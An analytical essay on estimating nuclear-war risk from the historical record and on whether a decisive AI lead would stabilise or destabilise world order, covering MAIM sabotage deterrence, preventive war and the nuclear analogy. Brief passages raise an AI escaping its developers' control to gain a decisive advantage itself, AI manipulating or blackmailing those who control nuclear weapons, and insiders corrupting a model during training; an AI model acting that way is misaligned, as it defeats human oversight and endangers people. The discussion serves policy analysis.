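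| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Likelihood ratio favouring a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1 |
| 1% | 44% | 2.1 |
| 3% | 8.5% | 11 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 59 |

Survival is evidence against the highest estimates of the risk of nuclear war. If the risk had averaged 5 per cent a year, we would have been very lucky to survive. But survival does little to show whether the annual risk is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. That difference matters, because over the next 81 years the lower figure implies an 8 per cent chance of nuclear war and the higher one a 56 per cent chance.

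In the invented example in which a nuclear war kills a billion people, the bomb reduced expected deaths only if the risk of such a war was below 0.04 per cent a year, or an average of one war every 2,500 years. Ruling out a higher risk at the usual 5 per cent threshold would take about 7,500 years without a nuclear war.

The risk was surely not the same every year. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis between one in three and even. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 per cent in each of the other 80 years, the chance of getting through all 81 years was 62 per cent. So our survival doesn't refute Kennedy's guess or do much to support it.

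### Counting near misses

Engineers face a similar difficulty with nuclear reactors, which seldom melt down. They break an accident into a chain of smaller failures and estimate how often each occurs. The cryptographer Martin Hellman has argued for applying this method, probabilistic risk analysis, to nuclear deterrence. He acknowledges that crises complicate the analysis because they can be more or less serious, whereas a cooling pump either works or fails.

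There is also too little data to estimate with confidence how likely the last steps towards nuclear war were. For B-59 to start a general nuclear war, Savitsky had to fire, the Americans had to reply with nuclear weapons, and the fighting had to spread beyond the sea. Burr and Blanton think that the United States would have made a nuclear response, and its carriers had nuclear depth charges. If each of the three steps had an even chance, the probability of general war was 12.5 per cent. If each had one chance in ten, it was 0.1 per cent.

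The same uncertainty affects any estimate based on a list of incidents. Suppose that historians agree on five near misses in 81 years and that each had the same chance of becoming a nuclear war.

| Chance that each near miss escalates | Implied annual risk | Chance that all five end safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 59% |
| 30% | 1.9% | 17% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 3% |

The five safe endings make the bottom row unlikely but do not rule out the other rows. The implied risk in the third row is thirty times that in the first.

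The same number of near misses can be evidence for a safer or a more dangerous world, depending on how often near misses are assumed to escalate. For example, the annual risk might be 0.1 per cent in a safer world and 1 per cent in a more dangerous one. If one near miss in ten escalates in both worlds, the safer world should have had about 0.8 near misses by now and the dangerous one about 8. Five near misses then favour the dangerous world by a factor of 68, which far outweighs the small advantage that survival gives the safer one. If instead both worlds have a near miss every ten years, but one in a hundred escalates in the safer world and one in ten in the dangerous one, five near misses that all ended well favour the safer world by a factor of 1.6.

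Waltz and Sagan in effect disagree about how to interpret a record of many alarms and no war. Someone who believes leaders are cautious concludes that alarms rarely lead to war, while someone who worries about accidents concludes that the system produces a lot of alarms.

A longer list of near misses doesn't settle how likely nuclear war was. Laplace's rule of succession, an old convention for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary escalation and one imaginary safe ending to the record. With five near misses, it gives a one in seven chance that a near miss escalates and an annual risk of 0.9 per cent. If new archives raised the number to twenty, the chance would fall to one in twenty-two and the annual risk would rise only to 1.1 per cent. This is because each new near miss adds an occasion on which war could have begun, but is also evidence that such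 occasions usually end safely. Details about particular incidents, such as proof that Savitsky needed nobody's permission, would change the estimate more.

It is also unclear which incidents belong on the list. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, rejects the impression left by Voice of America and other media that Russian leaders made 135 serious nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. He considers most of them frightening talk or symbolic gestures, with no change in force readiness. He makes at least one exception, for the signs of possible Russian nuclear use in autumn 2022. A researcher could count 135 incidents or one, and they would differ from Petrov's because the danger was a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons rather than a mistake.

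### Survivors and the anthropic shadow

Survivorship bias arises when only the cases that survived can be observed. A researcher who asks retired parachutists whether both their parachutes ever failed will hear of very few cases, however unreliable parachutes are. Nuclear history may have the same problem. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back will find that none happened, even if one was very likely. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) complains of a "survivability bias" in nuclear scholarship.

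Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the general argument in a 2010 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They called the set of catastrophes that nobody could find in their own past an "anthropic shadow". Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that observers would exist today if it did. Among the possible histories that contain observers today, the share that include the catastrophe is

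PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, that share is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Observers who took their own past as typical would greatly underestimate the danger. If Q is zero, they always find no catastrophe in their past, whatever P was. Applied to nuclear war, the argument seems to remove even the modest ratio of 2. Anyone able to ask the question is certain to find 81 safe years whether the risk was 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, so those years seem to be no evidence.

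This last step has drawn many objections. Several appear on the *Anthropic shadow* topic page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), posted on the same site, presents a paper in which the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the idea that such unobservable histories bias estimates of catastrophic risk.

Survival might still be ordinary evidence. Suppose 1,000 civilisations face an annual risk of nuclear war of 0.1 per cent, another 1,000 face a risk of 1 per cent, and any nuclear war kills everyone in the civilisation where it happens. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer civilisations and 443 of the more dangerous ones remain. Every survivor looks back on a past without nuclear war, as the anthropic shadow implies. But 68 per cent of the surviving civilisations are the safer kind, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind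 they live in should be 68 per cent confident that it is the safer one. This is the same answer as before, so taking the selection of survivors into account has not changed it.

A person born in 1940 could have died in a nuclear war at any time since 1949. Her survival is surely some evidence that the risk was low, even though she could not have lived to observe the other outcome. It would be odd if her granddaughter, who has only read about those years, had to disregard them as evidence. The strong version of the argument requires treating the existence of people in 2026 as given before considering anything else, and it is hard to see why anyone should.

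The formula correctly describes what survivors find, but that does not make a clean record worthless. The risk cannot be estimated simply by dividing the number of past nuclear wars by the number of years, however, because the result is zero in every world where anyone survives to calculate it. Selection can also reduce the number of near misses on record. If half of all near misses ended the world, survivors would tend to find only about half as many in their past as the true rate implies.

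The anthropic shadow applies only to wars that would kill nearly everyone. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, but more than two billion survived. A third conventional war between great powers would probably also have left most people alive, so survivorship bias can't explain why there has been none since 1945. Even a nuclear war that killed a billion people would leave most of humanity alive, and if Russia had used a small nuclear weapon in Ukraine in 2022, almost everybody would have survived. If the chance of a war (P) is 50 per cent and the chance that humanity survives it (Q) is 99 per cent, the war appears in 49.7 per cent of observed histories, so the distortion is very small.

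## Arguments that decisive AI would stabilise or destabilise world order

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are at least weak evidence about how nuclear weapons affect world order. Artificial intelligence has no comparable record, because no state has yet had the kind of AI advantage that people expect to stabilise or destabilise that order. Arguments about the effects of such an advantage rest on what AI systems can already do and on guesses about how governments would react.

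The boldest arguments involve a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to get the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep that position. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which the leader could achieve "complete world domination". Such a lead would probably come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people, or from superintelligence, which far surpasses them.

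### From a lead to dominance

AI gives one state dominance only if that state completes five steps. It must get well ahead, turn its lead into military or economic power, defeat its rivals' second-strike forces or make them irrelevant, prevent rivals from catching up or stealing its technology, and then keep its position. If each step has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of dominance is 59 per cent. At 70 per cent per step it falls to 17 per cent, and at 50 per cent to 3 per cent. People who disagree moderately about the probability of each step can therefore reach very different estimates of the chance of dominance.

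Multiplying guesses can also make dominance look less likely than it is, because an intelligence explosion would make several steps more likely at once. In such an explosion, AI systems build better AI systems in an accelerating cycle. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and each of the first four steps is 90 per cent likely if it does and 30 per cent likely if it doesn't. The chance of getting through all four is then about 14 per cent. Averaging the two cases first gives 42 per cent for each step and only 3 per cent for all four.

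Critics pointed out in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI, and the best Chinese models were still only months behind in late 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state could leap ahead by leaving AI research entirely to AI systems, which they call an intelligence recursion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that each work 100 times faster than a person. Even if these copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of it into a year. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this is arguably an early stage of the same process.

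The critics and Hendrycks could both be right about the gap. If a rival is six months behind when the leader's progress speeds up tenfold, the leader will make what used to be five years of progress by the time the rival reaches the point where the speed-up began. The rival will still be six months behind, but the gap in capability will be ten times as large. The outcome depends on what the leader can do in those six months.

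Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let a state dominate its rivals. A state with very advanced AI might easily defeat a rival that has only today's systems, but not one whose systems are slightly worse than its own. They suggest that if AI improved through thirty levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They add that catching up tends to be easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs.

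The evidence that a lead would quickly become military power is weaker still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think quick dominance rather unlikely. Military strength still depends on having many weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Fearon, the theorist of counterfactuals, makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from the think tank RAND by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. New weapons can matter, as when drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but Azerbaijan's opponent had no nuclear weapons.

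Some evidence of what AI systems can do now comes from incidents as well as tests. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the software company Hugging Face. But being able to break into a company's computers doesn't mean being able to disable an army. A political effect would be, for example, a government dropping a territorial claim because its rival had better AI, and there is no well-documented case of that.

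Leads are also hard to protect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security whose top level would stop even the best-resourced states. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. A state that stole the leader's model could catch up at once if it had the chips and skill to use it. AI might make leads easier to protect, since it can find and fix security flaws.

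An intelligence explosion would help the leading state least with the last step, keeping its position, because that requires controlling its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast development makes losing control more likely. No government would then have a decisive advantage, though the AI itself might have one.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upset deterrence too. Their possible routes to a monopoly include sensors that reveal every submarine, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any remaining missiles.

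Fearon thinks none of this is likely to work against a nuclear state that takes precautions. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, without being able to rehearse against the real target. If a state keeps 100 weapons in separate places and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is 90 per cent, which leaves about a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

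The attempts might not be independent, because a single flaw in a command network could disable many weapons at once. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. A cyberattack would also disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored.

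He is even more doubtful about a perfect defence. A state that no longer trusted its ballistic missiles could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. Russia already has a programme for a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Submarines could also hide in large lakes, out of reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces.

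Fearon also thinks subnuclear dominance would achieve less than its name suggests. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet neither China nor the United States can safely invade it. If Fearon is right, AI could make one state vastly richer and better armed without letting it conquer a nuclear rival.

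The argument has two weaknesses. First, Fearon concedes he has no answer to AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he considers mass manipulation fanciful. Rendall and colleagues object that being hard to imagine does not make a threat improbable. Second, countermeasures take time, and Fearon says their speed depends on politics and organisation. A government that needs five years to rebuild its deterrent is vulnerable if its rival needs only six months to find a way around it. Still, a leader considering a first strike would have to be confident that an untested plan would work perfectly, and better AI would not obviously provide that confidence. No state has publicly demonstrated a capability that would defeat a well-protected second strike.

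### Peace under one dominant power

Governments and companies often speak as if winning mattered more than anything else about AI. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Rendall and colleagues collect newer examples. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". President Trump, who was playing down calls for a slowdown in September 2026, has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so".

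Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had earlier written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first. These statements are about victory, advantage or democracy. Other people have argued more explicitly that peace would follow.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead in AI, so that it could use part of its lead to make AI safe and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The hope for peace is that if one state could disarm all the others, the rate at which great-power wars start would fall to zero, because such wars need at least two great powers.

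A great-power war rate of zero would not show how the dominant state treated everybody else. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime" based on AI surveillance, and Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Such a world would be stable in the narrowest sense, but it could involve a great deal of violence not included in a count of great-power wars.

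Dominance would also have to come about without a war. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence. Suppose the transition to dominance carried a 10 per cent risk of great-power war, after which there would be no more such wars. If the yearly risk without dominance is 1 per cent, the cumulative risk would reach 10 per cent after about ten and a half years. If it is 0.1 per cent, that would take about 105 years. We can hardly tell from survival since 1945 which of those two yearly risks of nuclear war is closer to the truth, so it is a poor guide to whether the transition is worth the risk.

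Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of a race with China is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, an American race to superintelligence could lead China to start competing.

### How fear of falling behind could start a war

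A state that expects a rival to become dominant may prefer to fight while it still can. To see when this makes sense, let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would lead to dominance, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *L* the loss from being dominated and *C* the expected cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

Suppose that a state would lose 100 units if it were dominated, and that any attack has an even chance of stopping the project. Covert sabotage that loses the state 2 units is worthwhile if *p*, the probability of domination without an attack, is above 4 per cent. Now suppose that a missile strike has a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, in which the state would lose 1,000 units. The expected loss from the strike is at least 100 units. The strike is never worthwhile, because even if domination were otherwise certain, an even chance of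 preventing it would be worth only 50 units.

But if leaders think domination would be as bad as nuclear war, *L* is 1,000 and the missile strike is worthwhile if *p* is above 20 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race would reason the same way. Much of the disagreement about preventive war is about how much leaders would risk to avoid being dominated.

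Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect restraint: many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But they also think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy's did in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the United States and China another reason to fight over it.

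Leaders' beliefs matter more here than the facts. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller (not the Mueller of the nuclear debate) points out that AI leads to war only if it gives a government a motive to attack and deterrence also fails. A false belief that a rival is close to dominance can provide that motive. He also notes that China might not want to stop American research, because it could let American companies do the expensive work and copy the results.

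AI progress is hard to observe and cannot be counted like missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues fear that both could enter a war expecting to win, and that one might not know hackers had already compromised its weapons. Fearon draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same danger, because he thinks that if neither side can be sure its systems will work, both may hesitate to start a complicated operation. Both effects are possible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether leaders realise how little they know, since a flaw they don't suspect won't make them cautious.

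Automated weapons add to the danger by leaving less time for decisions. A government that fears a sudden attack may delegate more of its response to machines. Several nuclear states have given assurances that humans will keep control of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their word. They mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launches, and expect the idea to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Researchers can study some of these pressures in simulated crises, but without real weapons at stake.

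A government that expects to lose its nuclear missiles may use them early, even if its fear is groundless. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. He proposes making second-strike forces more robust. This probably works in the long run, but building new forces can look threatening.

### Deterrence through sabotage

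Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the impulse to attack a rival's AI could help keep the peace. In March 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

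Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already roughly the situation. No great power would do nothing while another built superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the other state controlled the AI or lost control of it. Sabotage is also fairly easy. A state could begin with espionage, then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt a model during training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and the site would still be open to hackers and insiders.

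The proposal includes several measures to keep this standoff from turning into a war. Rivals should state in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and build large data centres away from cities. They should agree not to fortify these data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They should also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the standoff to gain time, and do not expect it to last for decades.

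MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name implies. A state with a second-strike force can wait, but waiting is dangerous under MAIM because sabotage works only before the rival succeeds. In this respect, MAIM is closer to a standoff between two vulnerable missile forces. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Iran could not threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation.

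Critics also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anybody. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. Suppose success is worth 100 units and a failed attempt loses 5. The state should then try if it has more than about a 5 per cent chance of success, so a rival would have to be almost certain of stopping it to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the state spend money on protection and steer it towards less alarming methods. They also doubt that any state would continue if the responses grew steadily harsher. That last point depends on threats well beyond sabotage, which bring back the danger of a larger war.

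The most detailed objection is that states can't see each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons. Spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials seem to have done before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025. Progress may come too suddenly for anyone to respond. Research is spread across many sites. Spying also raises tensions, because an agent who monitors a rival's model can steal it.

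A state that misses a real bid for dominance may lose everything, so it has reason to raise the alarm on weak evidence. Suppose that one large project in twenty is a real bid, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects. Only about 32 per cent of alarms are then genuine. If real bids always succeed, *p* after an alarm is also 32 per cent, far above the 4 per cent that justified covert sabotage in the earlier example and above the 20 per cent that justified a missile strike for leaders who thought domination as bad as nuclear war. Those leaders would have good reason to bomb a project that was probably harmless. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack and so tries to attack first.

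Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections should reduce them. They also argue that precise red lines are unnecessary, since no rival seems eager to test how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke nuclear retaliation. In response to the worry that a recursion could be over within days or weeks, they say that most projections give it months or years.

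They are right that the fair comparison is between a race with MAIM and a race without it. But the proposal goes beyond managing existing dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to expand their arsenals of cyberattacks on AI projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage. Both changes would probably make attacks more frequent, including mistaken ones. The inspections seem valuable, much more so than the larger arsenals, and a state could adopt inspections without expanding its arsenal.

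Events so far provide a limited test of the claim that MAIM is the default. Several companies have openly pursued superintelligence and research done entirely by AI, yet no government is publicly known to have sabotaged one of them to stop it. Governments may have done so secretly, or they may think the danger is still distant, but the threat has not visibly deterred the companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study but doubt that it could halt progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

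Frelinger and Mueller (2026), strategists at RAND, propose nearly the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to make the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. This is closer to the logic of a second strike, because a state that can absorb an attack has less reason to panic. But a rival that fears American dominance might see this resilience as preparation for it, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable.

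### Speed, information and commitment

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, also writing in the RAND volume, argues that reaching AGI quickly could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess what their rivals have. Once AGI exists, it could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and show leaders how an opponent might interpret their actions. If rivals used similar simulations, they would at least share some expectations about what leads to war.

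Her argument depends on the yearly risk of war staying much the same when development speeds up. At 0.5 per cent a year, the risk is 9.5 per cent over a dangerous period of twenty years and 2.5 per cent over one of five years. But if rushing raises the yearly risk to 2 per cent, the short period is as dangerous as the long one. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that rushing does raise it. Companies that once tested models for months before release now often give outside testers only days or weeks, and the policies of three leading companies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do.

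Kreps also assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress to adjust their expectations. She admits that a state may fall behind if it reveals its work while its rival hides. A model published by RAND treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which states have an incentive to accelerate until they find a way to coordinate. Her argument therefore depends heavily on transparency, which is harder to get in a fast race. Kreps expected full AGI to take fifteen to thirty years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to his forecast, which leaves less time to build the shared systems she has in mind.

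Whether better information makes peace more likely also depends on what the information is about. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) examines this with a general model of confrontation that is not specific to AI. Two parties escalate until one gives in or a disaster strikes at a level of escalation that neither can foresee. A party that gives in gets 1, the winner gets 1 plus the value it gains from winning, and both get 0 if disaster strikes. Each party has only an estimate of what winning would be worth to it. "Peace" in the model means that one party gives in before the disaster.

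If both parties put the value of winning at θ, the chance of peace is 2 / (2 + θ). This chance rises as each party learns its own value more accurately. A party that discovers it has little to gain gives in sooner, while one that discovers it has much to gain holds out longer. The first effect is stronger because either party can end the confrontation by giving in. The table shows the results when every value in a range is equally likely.

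| What winning may be worth | Chance of peace if each knows only the average | Chance of peace if each knows its own value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 0 to 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 0 to 10 | 29% | 53% |

This supports the hope that AI advisers could make war less likely by helping governments understand their own interests. But the table also shows that higher stakes can easily outweigh better information. The chance of peace is 80 per cent for two parties with poor information and low stakes, but only 53 per cent for two with perfect information and stakes ten times as high. If leaders come to believe that an AI race will decide who rules the world, better advice may not offset the higher stakes.

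The result is also narrower than the usual case for transparency. Sorokin and Winter assume that each party learns about its own stakes, so their model does not cover a state learning how strong its rival is or who is ahead in AI. The benefit is also less certain if only one side becomes better informed. When the two sides start out equally well informed, a small improvement in one side's information helps half as much as the same improvement for both. When they start out unequally informed, a one-sided improvement can make disaster more likely. The unequal case is the relevant one here because an AI lead is by definition unequal.

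In the same model, making escalation more dangerous does not change the chance of peace, because both parties give in earlier to compensate. The model assumes that both parties know how dangerous each level of escalation is. Under that assumption, faster weapons and shorter decision times would do no harm. Leaders who don't know what their own automated systems might do can't compensate by giving in earlier, just as Kennedy could not adjust to a nuclear torpedo he had never heard of.

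Even if both sides knew exactly who was ahead, the weaker one would still have a motive for preventive war. It would fear what the leader might do later, and the leader could not easily prove that it would never exploit its power. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments and monitor arms control. If a leader could build restraint into its systems in a way that rivals could check, they would have less reason to attack. Nobody has shown how to do this for superintelligence, and rivals would also have to believe that the leader could not secretly build a second system without the restraint.

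Binding commitments can also make threats more credible. Karl Mueller points out that by leaving the decision to a machine, a state could convince its enemies that it would retaliate. This might deter an attack on its data centres or missiles. But the machine would have to judge warnings like the false one Stanislav Petrov received in 1983, and a government that had bound itself could not overrule the machine.

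## When the nuclear record is evidence about AI

Petrov's false alarm happened in a nuclear warning centre, but it seems relevant to machines that might one day decide whether to retaliate for an attack on a data centre. Many arguments about AI and world order draw on nuclear history in this way. Whether that history is evidence about AI depends on what it is used to show.

### Three uses of an analogy

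A writer can take a concept from nuclear history, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they modelled MAIM on mutual assured destruction. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, gives the example of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who adapted the mathematics of heat conduction to describe electricity. A conceptual analogy like this succeeds if it proves fruitful, so Maxwell's could work even though electricity isn't a kind of heat.

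An analogy can also suggest that something is possible. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The great powers seriously discussed this proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. A similar plan for AI is therefore not absurd, though the great powers might not accept it.

The caution of nuclear rivals is a reason to expect caution from AI rivals only if AI shares the features that made the nuclear rivals cautious. Similarly, Pietsch points out that testing a drug on mice predicts its effect on people only if the drug causes recovery in both species and the differences between the species don't interfere.

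Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that much of the analogy's value doesn't depend on close similarity between the technologies, although critics often reject such lessons because the two are so different. The analogy supplies theories and vocabulary, widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, and helps them see what won't work. The differences can also be informative. Many of the works conclude that governments can't simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

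Her defence is convincing for concepts and possibilities, but less so for some of the warnings. The warning about inspections depends only on a difference between the two technologies. But Hatz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that, because Soviet spies penetrated the wartime American bomb project, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak at a similar rate. This prediction holds only if AI projects are vulnerable in the ways the bomb project was.

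### The transfer argument

An argument that uses the nuclear record to predict the effects of AI has this form:

1. Technology A had effect E through mechanism M.
2. Technology B has the features that M needs.
3. So B will have effect E.

Here A is nuclear weapons, E is a lower rate of great-power war, M is fear of retaliation, and B is AI. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, analyses similar inferences in development economics. Suppose small loans make households in one country better off because people use them to buy durable goods. The loans will help in the same way in a second country only if people there also spend them on durable goods. A study of the first country can't establish that, so the economist needs separate evidence from the second.

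The first premise is uncertain because Mueller and others doubt that the bomb was needed to keep the peace, and those who credit the bomb disagree about how it worked. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* calls the evidence behind nuclear theory thin, since it consists of a few crises, some models and a limited number of war games.

Francis Gavin argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that the theory of strategic stability grew out of poor historical analogies. Strategists in the 1950s feared a surprise attack because of Pearl Harbor and an accidental war because of 1914. But before Pearl Harbor, the United States had demanded that Japan give up its conquests, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. Most historians now think that the First World War resulted from deliberate political choices, not from mobilisation timetables.

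Gavin also thinks political agreement did more than the balance of weapons to calm the Cold War. The superpowers reached an understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority. Their relations deteriorated in the 1970s, after they had signed treaties meant to preserve mutual vulnerability. If he is right, peace rested partly on a political bargain, and the effect of AI on peace will depend heavily on what the United States and China want from each other.

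The second premise is uncertain because the AI systems in question mostly don't exist yet. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that nuclear weapons made great-power war rarer through fear of retaliation, and thinks that, if so, there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will have the features this mechanism needs. The probability that AI makes war rarer by this route is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent.

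The total probability that AI will make war rarer could be higher than this 30 per cent because, as Pietsch notes, the same effect can have other causes. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of making war rarer in some other way when this route fails, perhaps by making every country richer, the total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 per cent. Even if both premises are true, some other effect of AI could cancel out the benefit.

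Describing the mechanism more loosely makes the second premise easier to satisfy, but less follows from the argument. States with advanced AI will surely avoid wars they expect to ruin them, as nuclear states do, but this implies peace only if AI makes them expect war to be ruinous.

### Which nuclear features AI shares

A chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists six similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and six differences, but we can't judge whether the nuclear record is evidence about AI by counting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The similarities were real but weak evidence of life. For each feature of nuclear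 weapons, we therefore have to ask both whether AI shares it and whether deterrence depended on it.

Nuclear tests are hard to hide. In 1949 British and American weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive samples from the first Soviet test. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened. He expects no comparable signal when someone first builds a superintelligence, and thinks people may recognise it only gradually. But deterrence may not require a visible test. Israel has never openly tested nuclear weapons, yet other governments believe it has them. Rivals do have to believe the capability exists, and that may take longer with an AI system they have never seen in action.

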